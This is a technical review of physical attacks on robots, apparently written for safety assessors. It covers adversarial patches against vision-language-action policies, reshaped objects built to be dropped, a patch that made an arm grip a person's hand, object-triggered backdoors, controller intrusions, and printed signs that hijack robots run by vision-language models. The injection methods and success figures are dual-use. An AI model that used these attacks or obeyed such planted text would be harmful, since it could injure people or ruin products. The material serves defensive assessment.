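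*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 camera frames of a task and must then use one fixed patch for the rest. The attack finds the part of the image that the model weights most heavily and puts the patch there. It then optimises the pattern to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the task and to bend the arm's path sharply. The simulated robot failed 59% of the time on average when the attacker saw 10 frames, and 81% when the attacker saw 30. Wang and colleagues call the attacker's access gray-box, but the method uses the model's attention maps and gradients, so it needs much of the access a white-box attacker has.

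In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attack the policies with a patterned ball 3 cm in radius. Working only from the policies' outputs, they repeatedly ran the robot in simulation with two slightly different patterns and adjusted the ball towards the more disruptive one. This took about a week of computing. Of the attacks described here, this is the one tested on a diffusion policy, RDT.

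For **steering**, the attacker chooses a movement $a^\star$ and rewards the policy for matching it:

$$J = -\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - a_i^\star)^2$$

Each $a_i$ is one of the seven numbers, and $w_i$ is its weight. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) use this objective when they can see only the policy's outputs, and a similar one when they have white-box access. Their chosen movements include standing still and moving forward. They build the patch with an image-generating diffusion model, which starts from an ordinary picture and keeps the result looking natural. RDT also uses diffusion, but to generate movements. The output-only version takes about 205,000 queries per patch by default, so the attacker probably needs a copy of the policy or unrestricted access to it.

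An attacker can also disrupt the handling of **one chosen object** by changing only the patch's position $l$. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compute a patch that disturbs the network's values just before they become movements. They lay the 25 cm patch on the table beneath the object they want the robot to fail to handle. To target another object, the attacker moves the same patch.

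### The five studies compared

Four of the studies use LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks, and Yang and colleagues use another simulator. The table gives the share of tasks the robot completed without the attack (before the arrow) and with it (after the arrow).

| Study | Attacker's access | Policies attacked directly | Cameras | Tasks completed in simulation | Real-arm trials | Policies unseen by the attacker |
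|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | White-box access to a substitute | OpenVLA | One image in the attack's formula | 77% → 1% | Three tasks, repeated three times; all failed | OpenVLA-OFT: 98% → 6% for one version, 97% → 44% for four others; π0: 92% → 86% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gray-box, first frames only | OpenVLA, Hume | One overhead on the real arm | 19% with the patch (OpenVLA, 30 frames) | Two tasks, 50 runs per condition: 72% → 12%, 58% → 8% | Not tested |
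| Han and colleagues | White-box, or outputs only | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | One fixed on the real arm | Outputs only: 77% → 14%, 86% → 0% | One task, no count given | Differently trained versions of OpenVLA: 77% → 21% (outputs only) |
| Liu and colleagues | White-box access to a substitute | FastWAM | One fixed, one wrist | 96% → 33% | Effect reported, figures left to a supplement | Four policies: 93–99% → 26–50% |
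| Yang and colleagues | Outputs only | π0, RDT | One overhead, two wrist | Down 31 to 40 percentage points | Five tasks, no count given: 60% → 28% (π0), 43% → 18% (RDT) | Not tested |

The rows for Liu and colleagues show results for one of their two patches. FastWAM is a world action model, a type of policy that also learns to predict how a scene will change.

An assessor can't treat π0 as resistant just because one attack failed. Lu and colleagues' patch nearly disabled one version of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA, but hardly affected π0, which has a different design and different training data. Liu and colleagues' patch, computed on FastWAM and placed under the objects, cut π0's success from 93% to 26%. When they recomputed Lu and colleagues' attack on FastWAM and put that patch under the objects too, π0's success fell to 49%. The two studies differ in both the substitute model and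 the patch's placement, so it isn't clear which explains the different results.

### What happened on real arms

Lu et al. and Han et al. both report results under the heading "physical" that come entirely from simulation. They computed these patches on a model trained with images of real robots, then tested them on simulated robots. This measures whether a patch still works when the training data changes, but not whether it still works when printed.

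Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence from a real arm, which was controlled by OpenVLA. They printed an 18 cm patch and mounted it on a rigid support facing an overhead camera. Without the patch, the arm put a bottle into a pot in 36 of 50 attempts and moved a toy tiger between bowls in 29 of 50. With the patch, those counts fell to 6 and 4. Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large. But they report no runs with an ordinary printed sheet on the same support, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop the pattern caused.

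The other real-arm tests are harder to interpret:

- **Lu and colleagues** saw every run fail. If three tasks repeated three times means nine runs, the true failure rate could still be as low as 66%. They give no success rate without the patch.
- **Han and colleagues** showed an arm putting bread into a basket. It stopped when the printed patch entered the camera's view, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back.
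- **Yang and colleagues** report that about 81% of the simulated effect remained for RDT and 82% for π0. Their text describes these figures as drops in success, but the actual drops were 26 and 32 percentage points.

These results don't show that printing always weakens an attack. Wang and colleagues' printed patch reduced the robot's success rate by 50 to 60 percentage points, about as much as their simulations would suggest. However, that patch directly faced a fixed camera, and the robot had no wrist camera.

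### Clutter, blur and a moving camera

Lu and colleagues compare video of real and simulated robots to explain why physical attacks are harder. The real scenes contain more clutter, image noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, so a patch has to work in a wider range of pictures ($x$ and $t$ in the formula vary more). This explanation is reasonable, although they measured the gap in simulated "physical" tests.

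A wrist camera makes the attack harder because, as the arm reaches for an object, the patch grows in the image, changes shape and may pass out of view or behind the gripper. Liu and colleagues allow for this by calculating how the same patch appears to both cameras and hiding any part that lies behind an object. Lu and colleagues found that flat patches became more effective as they covered more of the image, with the robot's success rate falling from 80% to 21% as coverage rose from 3% to 10%. But Yang and colleagues found that a ball with a radius of 5 cm was less effective than one with a radius of 3 cm, because the larger ball often extended past the edge of the picture.

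**Blur** may not protect an arm much. Suppose the wrist camera from the earlier pixel check, 40 cm above the table, moves at 0.25 m/s with an exposure of a hundredth of a second. It travels 2.5 mm during the exposure. Liu and colleagues' patch has 50 coloured squares along each side, each 5 mm wide, so the image would blur by half a square's width and most of the pattern should remain visible. A faster arm, or a dim room that needs longer exposures, would blur it more.

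The patch also needs to cover enough pixels. On one group of tasks, Han and colleagues found that white-box patches had a modest effect when they covered at most 1% of the image, but the failure rate reached 77% at 2% coverage and 99% at 5%. In an image 224 pixels wide, the size Lu and colleagues use for OpenVLA, a square patch covering 2% is about 32 pixels across. That is close to the width at which the drone decal began to fail, but the small card from the earlier pixel check would still span about 48 pixels.

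### Two cameras with the same patch in view

A second camera helps when it can't see the attack. Yang and colleagues varied which of the robot's three cameras could see the ball. In uncluttered scenes, π0's success fell by 40 percentage points when all three could see it, 21 when only the wrist cameras could, and 15 when only the overhead camera could. They conclude that wrist images matter more, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the robot has two wrist cameras and one overhead.

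An attacker can instead put the patch where every camera will see it. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving the same patch around the table. π0 completed 26% of its tasks when the patch was beneath an object, and between 51% and 83% when it was at the centre, lower left or lower right of the table, as seen by the fixed camera. The other four policies showed the same pattern.

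The wrist camera may explain this, because the gripper carries it towards the object and therefore towards the patch. With a 60-degree lens, a 25 cm patch spans about half the picture's width from 40 cm away and all of it from 22 cm. Liu and colleagues didn't switch off either camera, so this is only a guess. Either way, an assessor should test patterns where the arm picks things up, as well as in an empty corner of the table.

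### Did the attacker control the arm, or did a new object confuse it?

Learned policies often fail when their surroundings look unfamiliar, so a failed task doesn't show that the attacker controlled the arm. In Yang and colleagues' simulator, ordinary changes in lighting, materials and clutter reduced π0's average success by about 41 percentage points without any attack. The patterned ball reduced it by 40 points in uncluttered scenes. The researchers report no test with a plain ball, so some of that drop may come from having an unfamiliar object on the table.

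Three of the studies also tested a harmless or random pattern, so we can calculate the attack's net success rate in making the task fail. All the results below are from simulation.

| Policy, study and access | Completed without a patch | With a harmless or random patch | With the adversarial patch | Net success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (Lu and colleagues, white-box) | 76.5% | 71.7% | 0.5% | 71.2 points |
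| OpenVLA (Han and colleagues, outputs only) | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14.0% | 46.5 points |
| π0-FAST (Han and colleagues, outputs only) | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% | 79.2 points |
| FastWAM (Liu and colleagues, white-box) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% | 29.8 points |
| LaWAM (Liu and colleagues, unseen) | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% | 55.5 points |
| π0 (Liu and colleagues, unseen) | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% | 50.3 points |

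The computed patterns matter, but policies differ in how much any patch disturbs them. For FastWAM, a random patch caused more than half of the total drop. On tasks that test spatial relations, FastWAM completed 55% with the random patch and 58% with one of the two computed patches, so computing that pattern gave the attacker no advantage there.

Even a high net success rate shows only that the pattern caused the failure. Evidence of steering requires showing that the arm made the chosen movement. Han and colleagues measured the share of steps that matched their target. With OpenVLA, it was 82% for white-box patches and 67% for output-only ones, compared with 25% without a patch. This is the best evidence of control in the five studies, but they don't report the share for a harmless patch, and they describe the arm freezing, which a confused policy might do anyway. They also report patches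 that made the real arm move forward. Producing different movements on demand is more convincing than making the arm stop, but without trial counts it's hard to say how reliable this is.

The evidence for targeting one object is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested six tasks in which the robot has to move two objects, with the patch beneath the second. Across 300 runs on five policies, the robots completed the whole task 10 times with one computed patch and 7 times with the other. In 87% and 90% of the failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly. However, it does so before it reaches the patch, and this test had no random patch for comparison. Any disruptive pattern there might produce much the same result, although a less effective one would let more runs succeed. The targeting was less precise on π0, where the robot handled the first object correctly in only 63%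 and 69% of failed runs.

Yang and colleagues show that attacks can disrupt diffusion policies. They measured how far the gripper strayed from its normal path, but didn't test whether an attacker could send the arm to a chosen destination. The diffusion policy RDT refines its actions over several steps, but this didn't protect it, probably because the same misleading images guide every step.

An arm can cause harm without going where the attacker wants. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, the gripper strayed from its normal path by an average of 19% to 27% of the distance between the path's start and end. For a 40 cm reach, that is 8 to 11 cm, more than the 5 cm clearance in the earlier timing example. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because diffusion policies start from random numbers and the researchers don't report how much two undisturbed runs differ. An assessor should measure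 the arm's largest deviation over repeated normal runs, then compare it with the deviation in runs with a pattern present and with the distance to the nearest person or fixture.

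## Grippers and assembly-line arms: objects, fixtures and controllers

Many arms use a camera only to decide where to grip, and conventional software then plans the movement. A patterned object, like the ball Yang and colleagues used against learned policies, might mislead these arms too. An attacker can also tamper with the object the arm has to pick up, so that the arm detects it correctly, closes on the intended spot and still drops it. An assembly-line arm may have no camera, in which case the attacker has to find other inputs to attack.

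### How a planner scores a grasp

A grasp planner is a program that chooses where the fingers should close. The one that Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Dex-Net 2.0* is a good example, because later attack studies used it or its predecessor. It takes a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour, and works in four steps:

1. It looks for pairs of points where the object's surface faces in opposite directions, so that two fingers could press on it from either side. This gives several hundred candidate grasps.
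2. For each candidate, it cuts out a small piece of the depth image and rotates it to line up with the fingers.
3. A neural network estimates the chance that the grasp will succeed.
4. The arm carries out the highest-scoring grasp that it can reach without hitting the table.

The score is

$$Q(u, y) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid u, y]$$

where $u$ is the grasp, $y$ is the depth image, and $S$ is 1 if the grasp succeeds and 0 if it fails.

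The planner makes mistakes even without an attacker. With a refined search for candidate grasps, the arm succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts to pick up objects of 40 household kinds. Of the 69 grasps that the network rated above 50%, 68 succeeded. With the basic search and ten other unfamiliar objects, the success rate was 80%. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the arm drops ordinary objects before blaming a drop on an attack.

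Mahler and colleagues trained the network on 6.7 million simulated depth images. In the simulation, every object weighed 1 kg, with its weight centred in the box that encloses it, and the friction between finger and object was usually close to a standard value. The score therefore depends on assumptions about weight and friction that the network can't correct from a depth image.

### Why a high-scoring grasp can fail

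Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of an object of mass $m$, each with force $N$. Friction can hold the object up only if

$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If the object's centre of mass is a horizontal distance $r$ from the line between the fingers, gravity also tries to rotate it. Soft fingertips can resist the rotation only if

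$$N \ge \frac{mgr}{2\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how well each fingertip resists twisting.

The illustrative cases below set $\gamma$ to 5 mm and apply the two conditions separately. A real fingertip has to meet both at once, so it would need somewhat more force.

| 1 kg object | Force needed from each finger |
|---|---|
| Ordinary surface ($\mu = 0.6$), weight centred | 8 N |
| Slippery surface ($\mu = 0.3$), weight centred | 16 N |
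| Ordinary surface, weight 2 cm off centre | 20 N |

A gripper set to 12 N would lift only the first object, but all three could look identical to the planner. An attacker who can change a carton's contents or surface friction doesn't need access to the model or a computed pattern.

**Transparent and shiny objects** can make the depth image itself wrong. Light from a depth camera can pass through clear plastic or reflect away from polished metal, which leaves gaps or false distances. Mahler and colleagues' software filled gaps in the image before planning, but some of their most common failures still occurred when the camera missed a thin part of an object and the planner treated that space as free. These failures were accidental, but a supplier who switches to clear packaging could cause similar ones, deliberately or not.

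A printed pattern has little direct effect on a planner like this one, because the network doesn't receive colours. It could still interfere indirectly, since some patterns disturb the depth estimates of stereo cameras and the software in these tests used colour to separate the object from the background.

### Objects reshaped to be dropped

Early researchers of adversarial objects looked for shapes that are hard to grip anywhere. In *Adversarial Grasp Objects*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) altered cylinders, prisms and bottles while keeping them similar to the originals. Their three methods lowered a computed graspability score by 11% to 36%. They report that physical tests on 3D-printed versions of some of the objects confirmed the effect.

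Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AdvGrasp*, argue that this goal often leads to conspicuous deformations. They start with one grasp that works and reshape the object so that the grasp fails. Their program moves the object's centre of mass away from the fingers, which increases $r$ in the formula above, and tilts the surface where the fingers touch. A penalty keeps the new shape smooth.

They tested the method in simulation on 20 everyday objects, including a soup can and a toy aeroplane. With a two-finger gripper, the average force needed to lift a 1 kg object rose from 19.8 to 26.1 newtons, calculated from their results for each object. The force rose for 14 objects, quadrupling for a strawberry and a knife. It fell for the other six, making them easier to lift, and halved for the toy aeroplane.

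The physical test covered only two objects, a soup can and a bottle. The researchers 3D-printed an original and an altered version of each and added lead balls to bring the weight to 1 kg. The gripper lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions, but the researchers don't say how many times they repeated the test. They set the gripping force to 20 N for the can and 30 N for the bottle. Both settings fall between the average forces that the original and altered versions needed in simulation (16 N and 32 N for the can, 28 N and 33 N for the bottle), so a somewhat firmer grip might have held the altered objects too.

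The attack targets only the original grasp, and a planner that observes the altered object may choose a different one. An arm that repeats a stored grasp for every part of the same type lacks that protection, so the attack may be more relevant to a simple arm on a production line than to an arm with a modern planner. However, the attacker would have to supply the altered parts, and an ordinary check of dimensions or weight distribution might catch them.

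Rechecking the grasp with another neural network may not help. The researchers tried an existing network that labels grasps as good or bad from the shape near the fingers, and it missed most of the grasps their attack had spoiled.

### Attacks that change the score itself

An attacker can also make the planner misjudge an object without altering the object itself. *AdvGrasp* describes a 2024 study in which Alharthi and Brandão lowered the scores of good grasps by changing a single pixel or placing a barely visible ball in the scene. A lower score could make the arm reject a good grasp, but it doesn't make that grasp less secure.

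Newer planners use colour and depth together. In *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) computed patches for these planners in order to protect people. Grasp planners tend to treat a human hand as something to pick up, according to *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), which proposed an earlier version of the method for colour images. The safety software finds the hand in the camera image and pastes a patch over it, which changes the planner's scores and steers the gripper away from the hand.

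The method relies on the planner's scores being easy to change, which would also help an attacker. But Xie and colleagues edit the colour and depth images inside the robot's computer. A printed sheet would supply only the patch's colour, and they describe these planners as more sensitive to depth. An attacker without access to that computer would probably need a raised surface as well as a printed pattern.

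### A patched card and a gripped hand

*Physical Adversarial Attack on a Robotic Arm* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known physical attack on this kind of arm. The target was a UR10e, a widely used collaborative arm, which an industrial company had set up to take cards from visitors. A camera on the gripper sent images to an object detector, which located the card. The arm followed the card until the reported position had stayed the same for two seconds, then closed its gripper.

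The researchers wanted the detector to report the person's hand as the card. They had white-box access to the detector and knew how the rest of the software used its output. They computed the patch from 50 photographs, allowing for different cards, positions and sizes, and attached a printed copy to the card.

| Attacker's goal | Digital test (30 images) | Real arm (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted: move the reported position off the card | 100% | 90% |
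| Targeted: move it to the hand | 23% | 25% |

The targeted attack made the gripper close on the person's hand in 5 of 20 trials. In the other 15, the gripper still missed the card. With so few trials, the true rate of closing on the hand could be between about 9% and 49%. Jia and colleagues also report a combined success rate of 57.5%, but this averages two different goals and is a poor measure of the danger to a hand.

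The 100% success rate in the digital test also needs careful reading, because any change in the reported position counted as a success. The smallest change was half a pixel in an image 2,000 pixels wide, which wouldn't affect how an arm grips a card. The average was 445 pixels, but this includes images in which the detector found no card and reported a corner of the picture instead.

The two-second rule filtered out brief errors, but it also made the arm easy to stop. With a patch in view, the reported position often jumped so much that the gripper couldn't take the card even when the detector drew the correct box. The researchers report no trials with a harmless printed sheet, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the computed pattern. The arm's built-in force limits protected participants from serious injury.

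This is still good evidence that a printed pattern can make a real arm move dangerously. It is weaker evidence about factories, because the system was a demonstration and the attacker had detailed information from its computers. The researchers note that the patch was easy to see and that a filter that recognises hands might have stopped the attack.

An attacker who can tamper with the model beforehand gets much more reliable control. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested this on two arms, one made by FANUC, a large manufacturer of factory robots. A physical object in the scene triggered the hidden behaviour and made the arm choose the wrong target or put a part in the wrong place. The attacks and normal work both succeeded 8 to 10 times out of 10 in every test. Under the first-boundary rule, this is a supply-chain attack.

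In some of these cases, touch sensors in the fingertips could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the camera. They can detect when an object starts to slip, and the gripper can then tighten or put the object down. They wouldn't stop the arm from reaching for a person's hand, because they respond only after contact. No touch sensor is reported in the experiments described here, so their value against a deliberate attack is still an inference.

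### What a fenced cell leaves open

An assembly-line arm usually works in a cell, a fenced area with fixed lighting where parts of a known type arrive in a known position. The fence keeps passers-by out, and the parts rarely change. Many of these arms move between taught positions, points that an engineer has recorded in advance. If the arm has no camera, a printed pattern can't affect it.

The same regularity helps an attacker who gets something into a camera's view, because a pattern can be small if it only has to work in one nearly constant view. An assessor should therefore count the fence as a defense because it keeps people out, but shouldn't assume that fixed lighting makes a vision model harder to fool.

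The table lists the inputs that usually remain. The entries are judgements about typical sites, not experimental results.

| Input | Who can alter it | Likely effect | Possible independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and packaging | Suppliers, carriers, warehouse staff | Wrong grip, a drop or a jam | Weight, or how far the gripper closes |
| Position markers and fixtures | Maintenance staff, cleaners, visitors inside the cell | Every part lands with the same error | Touching a fixed reference point |
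| Inspection camera | Suppliers, through the part's surface | A faulty part passes or a good one fails | A mechanical gauge, or samples checked by a person |
| Presence sensor | Anyone who can reach the sensor | The arm moves without a part or waits for one | Gripper opening or weight |

A fixture is a frame that holds a part in place while the arm works on it. If someone loosens a fixture or moves a marker, the arm may make every movement as programmed and still put every part in the wrong place. Rotating a marker can do more damage than shifting it. If the software uses a marker to locate a hole 300 mm away, turning the marker by one degree moves the calculated position of the hole by about 5 mm.

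An attack on an inspection camera would aim to get a defective part accepted. It is unusual because it may not change the arm's movement, and the harm might appear months later in a finished product. A dishonest supplier has a clear motive and controls the surface that the camera examines, but would still need to know a good deal about the inspection model or be able to submit many trial parts.

### One millimetre in two jobs

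Whether any of these changes matters depends on the job's tolerance. For example, if someone moves a marker by 1 mm and the arm then places everything 1 mm to one side, the error may be acceptable in some jobs but not in others.

A 1 mm shift is harmless if the arm is stacking boxes on a pallet with 10 mm gaps between them. Every box moves by the same amount, so the whole stack sits slightly to one side and the gaps stay the same.

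If the arm is inserting a 10.0 mm pin into a 10.1 mm hole, the pin has 0.05 mm of clearance on each side when centred, so a 1 mm shift is 20 times too large. A bevelled edge 0.5 mm wide would guide in a pin up to 0.55 mm off centre, but a pin 1 mm off would hit the flat surface beside the hole.

The same arithmetic applies to a camera. If the image covers 400 mm with 2,000 pixels, each pixel covers 0.2 mm, and the pin tolerates an error of only a quarter of a pixel. A half-pixel change, which did not matter when gripping a card, would be enough to make the pin miss.

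Gripping can tolerate some position error. As a baseline, Mahler and colleagues tested a planner that matches the depth image to a stored 3D model. Its position estimates for known objects had a median error of 4.5 mm, yet it gripped them successfully in 95% of trials. A system with that error couldn't insert the pin without a fixture or some other guide, even with no attacker present.

A position error too small to cause a jam but large enough to weaken the product may be more dangerous than one that jams a pin in a tight fit. The jam produces a large force, so an arm that measures force can stop, but a weld or a line of glue 1 mm out of place could go unnoticed for an entire shift. The assessor should look for tasks where the position matters and nothing afterwards measures it.

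### Intrusions into the controller

An arm without a camera gets its positions from a program and its calibration data, the stored measurements that relate joint angles to points in space. An attacker who changes these can move the arm anywhere its safety functions allow, without altering its physical surroundings. The controller and the network therefore usually deserve more attention than printed patterns in a fenced cell.

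The attacks in this part are intrusions, not environmental attacks, and better cameras wouldn't stop them.

In the classic study, *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took control of a commercial ABB arm through weaknesses in its controller. One attack they considered changes the arm's calibration or control-loop settings to make it less accurate, which could ruin products without an obvious fault. Another changes what the operator's screen shows, for example by reporting that the motors are off when they are on, so a person who trusted the display might walk into the cell.

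The weaknesses are old, and a current controller may not have them. Their effects are still useful for planning because they don't depend on one manufacturer's mistake. Changing a calibration value has the same result as moving a marker, but an intruder can do it remotely, adjust the value over time and restore it before anyone measures the arm.

*CORMAND2* (Pu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a deception attack that changes how an industrial robot moves while sending the factory's supervisory system false data that look normal. Software that searches those data for unusual movements would find nothing. A ship has the same problem when it checks its course using a false satellite position. As with the ship, the defense is to measure the result in a way the intruder can't tamper with.

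*CyRRA* (2022) proposes using one system to control a robot arm's movement and a separate one to verify it, as a last defence against remote hijacking. The two systems are only truly separate if they don't share a network.

The two kinds of attack can also support each other. Jia and colleagues assumed that the arm's controller was well protected, but that the attacker could read information from the separate computers that processed the images. They used this information to compute their patch. Protecting the vision computer from intruders therefore also makes an environmental attack harder.

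### What the rules require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has long focused on accidents and faults. Feng and colleagues argue that assessing cybersecurity separately from this kind of safety can miss risks that involve both, such as altered control software that changes how a machine moves. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which replaced the 2011 edition, partly addresses this by adding cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect the robot's safety. It also includes the contact limits previously in ISO/TS 15066, so an assessor should check which edition a supplier used.

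Following the standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It replaces a directive from 2006. Two of its requirements concern deliberate attacks:

- **Protection against corruption.** Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer has to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional changes, and the machine has to record evidence of interventions in that software.
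- **Control systems.** Where the risks call for it, these must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation.

The requirement for control systems is broad and might cover a patch on a part or a tampered marker, but it doesn't mention either or prescribe a test. The assessor should ask the supplier which attacks the risk assessment considered, and whether these included attacks through the camera or the parts.

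Both sets of rules also mainly cover hazards to people. A 1 mm change that spoils a day's production without endangering anyone may meet every safety requirement, so the factory has to set its own limit for that kind of error and decide how to measure it.

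## Written instructions placed in the scene

Unlike a patch, a printed instruction can mislead a robot that reads it correctly. The robots at risk use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to make decisions. The robot's software gives the model a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the operator's task and the latest camera images. The model replies in text with a decision, such as which roof to land on, and conventional software carries it out.

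Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, point out that a model can't tell from an image who wrote a sign or how far to trust it. It may therefore give a poster the same authority as the operator. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe an example with a small robotic car. GPT-4o identified a possible collision if the car drove forward, then instructed it to proceed because a sign suggested this was safe. Liu and colleagues argue that screening signs for malicious wording doesn't solve the problem, because an innocent sentence can still do harm if it overrides the robot's task.

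### How CHAI chooses a sign

Burbano and colleagues tried the same method, CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), on two drone tasks, a driving system and a small real vehicle, so it is a useful test of whether an attack carries over between platforms.

Burbano and colleagues assume black-box access. The attacker can't touch the robot or its software, but can put up a sign or a removable display where the robot will see it. The attacker can also query the same model beforehand and knows both the robot's task and its system prompt. They justify assuming knowledge of the prompt by noting that product documents often disclose system prompts and that others leak. That is plausible for a drone running published software, but less so for a closed commercial product. They don't report how much less effective the attack would be without the prompt.

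The attacker looks for one sign that works in many pictures of the scene:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i^t\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the sign's wording and appearance, $I_i$ is one of $n$ pictures, and $g$ adds the sign to it. The model $f$ receives the altered picture with the text prompt $p$, and $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Using many pictures serves the same purpose as expectation over transformation, but the attacker has no gradients, so they have to search by trial and error.

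In the first stage of the search, another language model proposes short phrases, then proposes more based on which ones worked. In the second, the program tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the best and samples more like them. The method can also vary font, size and position, but the experiments varied only wording and colour, with at most ten phrases, to limit the number of queries.

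### CHAI's results on four tasks

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that can run on a local computer. The first three rows below show results on the pictures used to design the signs. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal without a sign, and the number after it is the share with one.

| Task and attacker's goal | Test material | GPT-4o | InternVL |
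|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking: accept a civilian car as the police car the drone is looking for | Simulated images | 0% → 92.0% | 14.5% → 92.5% |
| Driving: choose an unsafe manoeuvre, such as proceeding instead of braking | Real street photographs, sign added digitally | 6.2% → 81.8% | 29.4% → 54.7% |
| Emergency landing: choose the crowded roof over the empty one | Simulated images | 0% → 72.8% | 15.5% → 66.4% |
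| Small robotic car: proceed towards an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | Printed sign, onboard camera | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Same car, sign beside its path | Printed sign, onboard camera | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

Burbano and colleagues report a best result of 95.5% for aerial tracking, but their detailed results show only the 92.0% and 92.5% above. For drone landing, UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* gives 68.1%, while the revised paper gives 72.8%.

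All of these figures count the model's answers. Even for the real car, the researchers photographed the scene from its camera under different conditions and recorded the model's decision, but reported no collision count. The result is good evidence that a printed sign works through a real camera, but weaker evidence of how a moving car would behave. The only closed-loop figure comes from a flight simulator, where a drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but flew to the hazardous one in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign.

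The tests also lack a harmless sign for comparison. This matters little for GPT-4o, which almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign, but it matters more for InternVL on the driving task, where it often chose the attacker's manoeuvre anyway. On pictures not used to design the sign, InternVL's rate rose only from 33% without a sign to 51% with one, and both figures varied by about 15 points either way. GPT-4o's rates with a sign hardly changed on new pictures (71% for landing, 91% for tracking and 82% for driving).

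The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 6% of the time with optimised colours and a poor phrase, 26% with good phrases in plain colours, and 73% with both optimised.

### CHAI compared with SceneTAP and with patches

*SceneTAP* (2024), an earlier method, uses a vision-language model to choose misleading text and its position for one particular picture. In its original tests, it raised the average attack success rate on three open models from 26% to 57%. Burbano and colleagues adapted it to their three tasks. With GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded in 6% of landing tests (compared with 73% for CHAI), 56% of driving tests (82% for CHAI) and 77% of tracking tests (92% for CHAI).

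The claim that CHAI is up to ten times as effective therefore depends on the landing task. With InternVL on the driving task, the two methods had similar success rates (48% and 55%). The comparison also favours CHAI because it learns from many failed attempts, while SceneTAP makes only one attempt. SceneTAP, however, is given the exact picture the robot will see. When Burbano and colleagues gave CHAI the exact pictures too, its success rate on the landing task rose to 84% for those pictures but fell to 48% on new ones.

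They also tried an adversarial patch on the landing task, with white-box access to a third model. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning resists a patch but can be misled by a readable sign. They didn't test CHAI on that model, so the figures don't show directly how much better text works.

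### Why the method carries over, and what limits it

CHAI works on different robots because they use the same kind of model, and often the same one. An attacker only has to predict the model's output when the sign is in view, not how a drone tilts or a car steers. The method carried over between tasks, but Burbano and colleagues made new signs for each one. They use "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, not on another model or robot.

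**How often the software consults the model** affects how likely the attack is to succeed. If a drone queries the model only once, just before landing, the sign has to be readable at that moment, but one wrong answer decides where the drone lands. If the software acts only after five matching answers, a sign that fools the model 73% of the time would succeed in about 20% of landings if the answers were independent, though they probably aren't.

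**Legibility** can be estimated from the earlier pixel count. With the 60-degree, 1,920-pixel camera, a letter 30 cm tall covers 25 pixels at 20 metres but only 5 at 100 metres, barely enough to form it. Rain may offer little protection. With simulated rain on the new pictures, GPT-4o's rate stayed at 72% for landing and fell to 80% for tracking.

**Lower-level checks** can block a decision after the model has made it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes 110 simulated trials with commands designed to take a drone outside its permitted zone. The model refused the command in 48 trials, separate software blocked it in the other 62, and no drone left the zone. These trials didn't use signs, but the software would block such a command wherever it came from. It wouldn't protect people on a crowded roof inside the zone, so the limits have to cover each kind of harm they are meant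 to prevent.

This attack doesn't work on robots with no language model in their control software, which include many conventional drones and most preprogrammed arms. The experiments described here didn't test vision-language-action models, so they don't show whether a sign would redirect an arm controlled by one.

### Notes on a robot arm's table

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test for robot arms. They photographed a real workspace from above, with a printed note on the table, and asked three models to plan a sorting task. The arm never moved; an attack counted as successful if the model chose the object and basket the attacker wanted.

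Across 20 notes, the attacks succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note in the same place never produced the attacker's result, so the net success rates are the same. The 5,670 trials the study reports are 567 combinations repeated ten times each, so they provide less evidence than 5,670 independent trials would.

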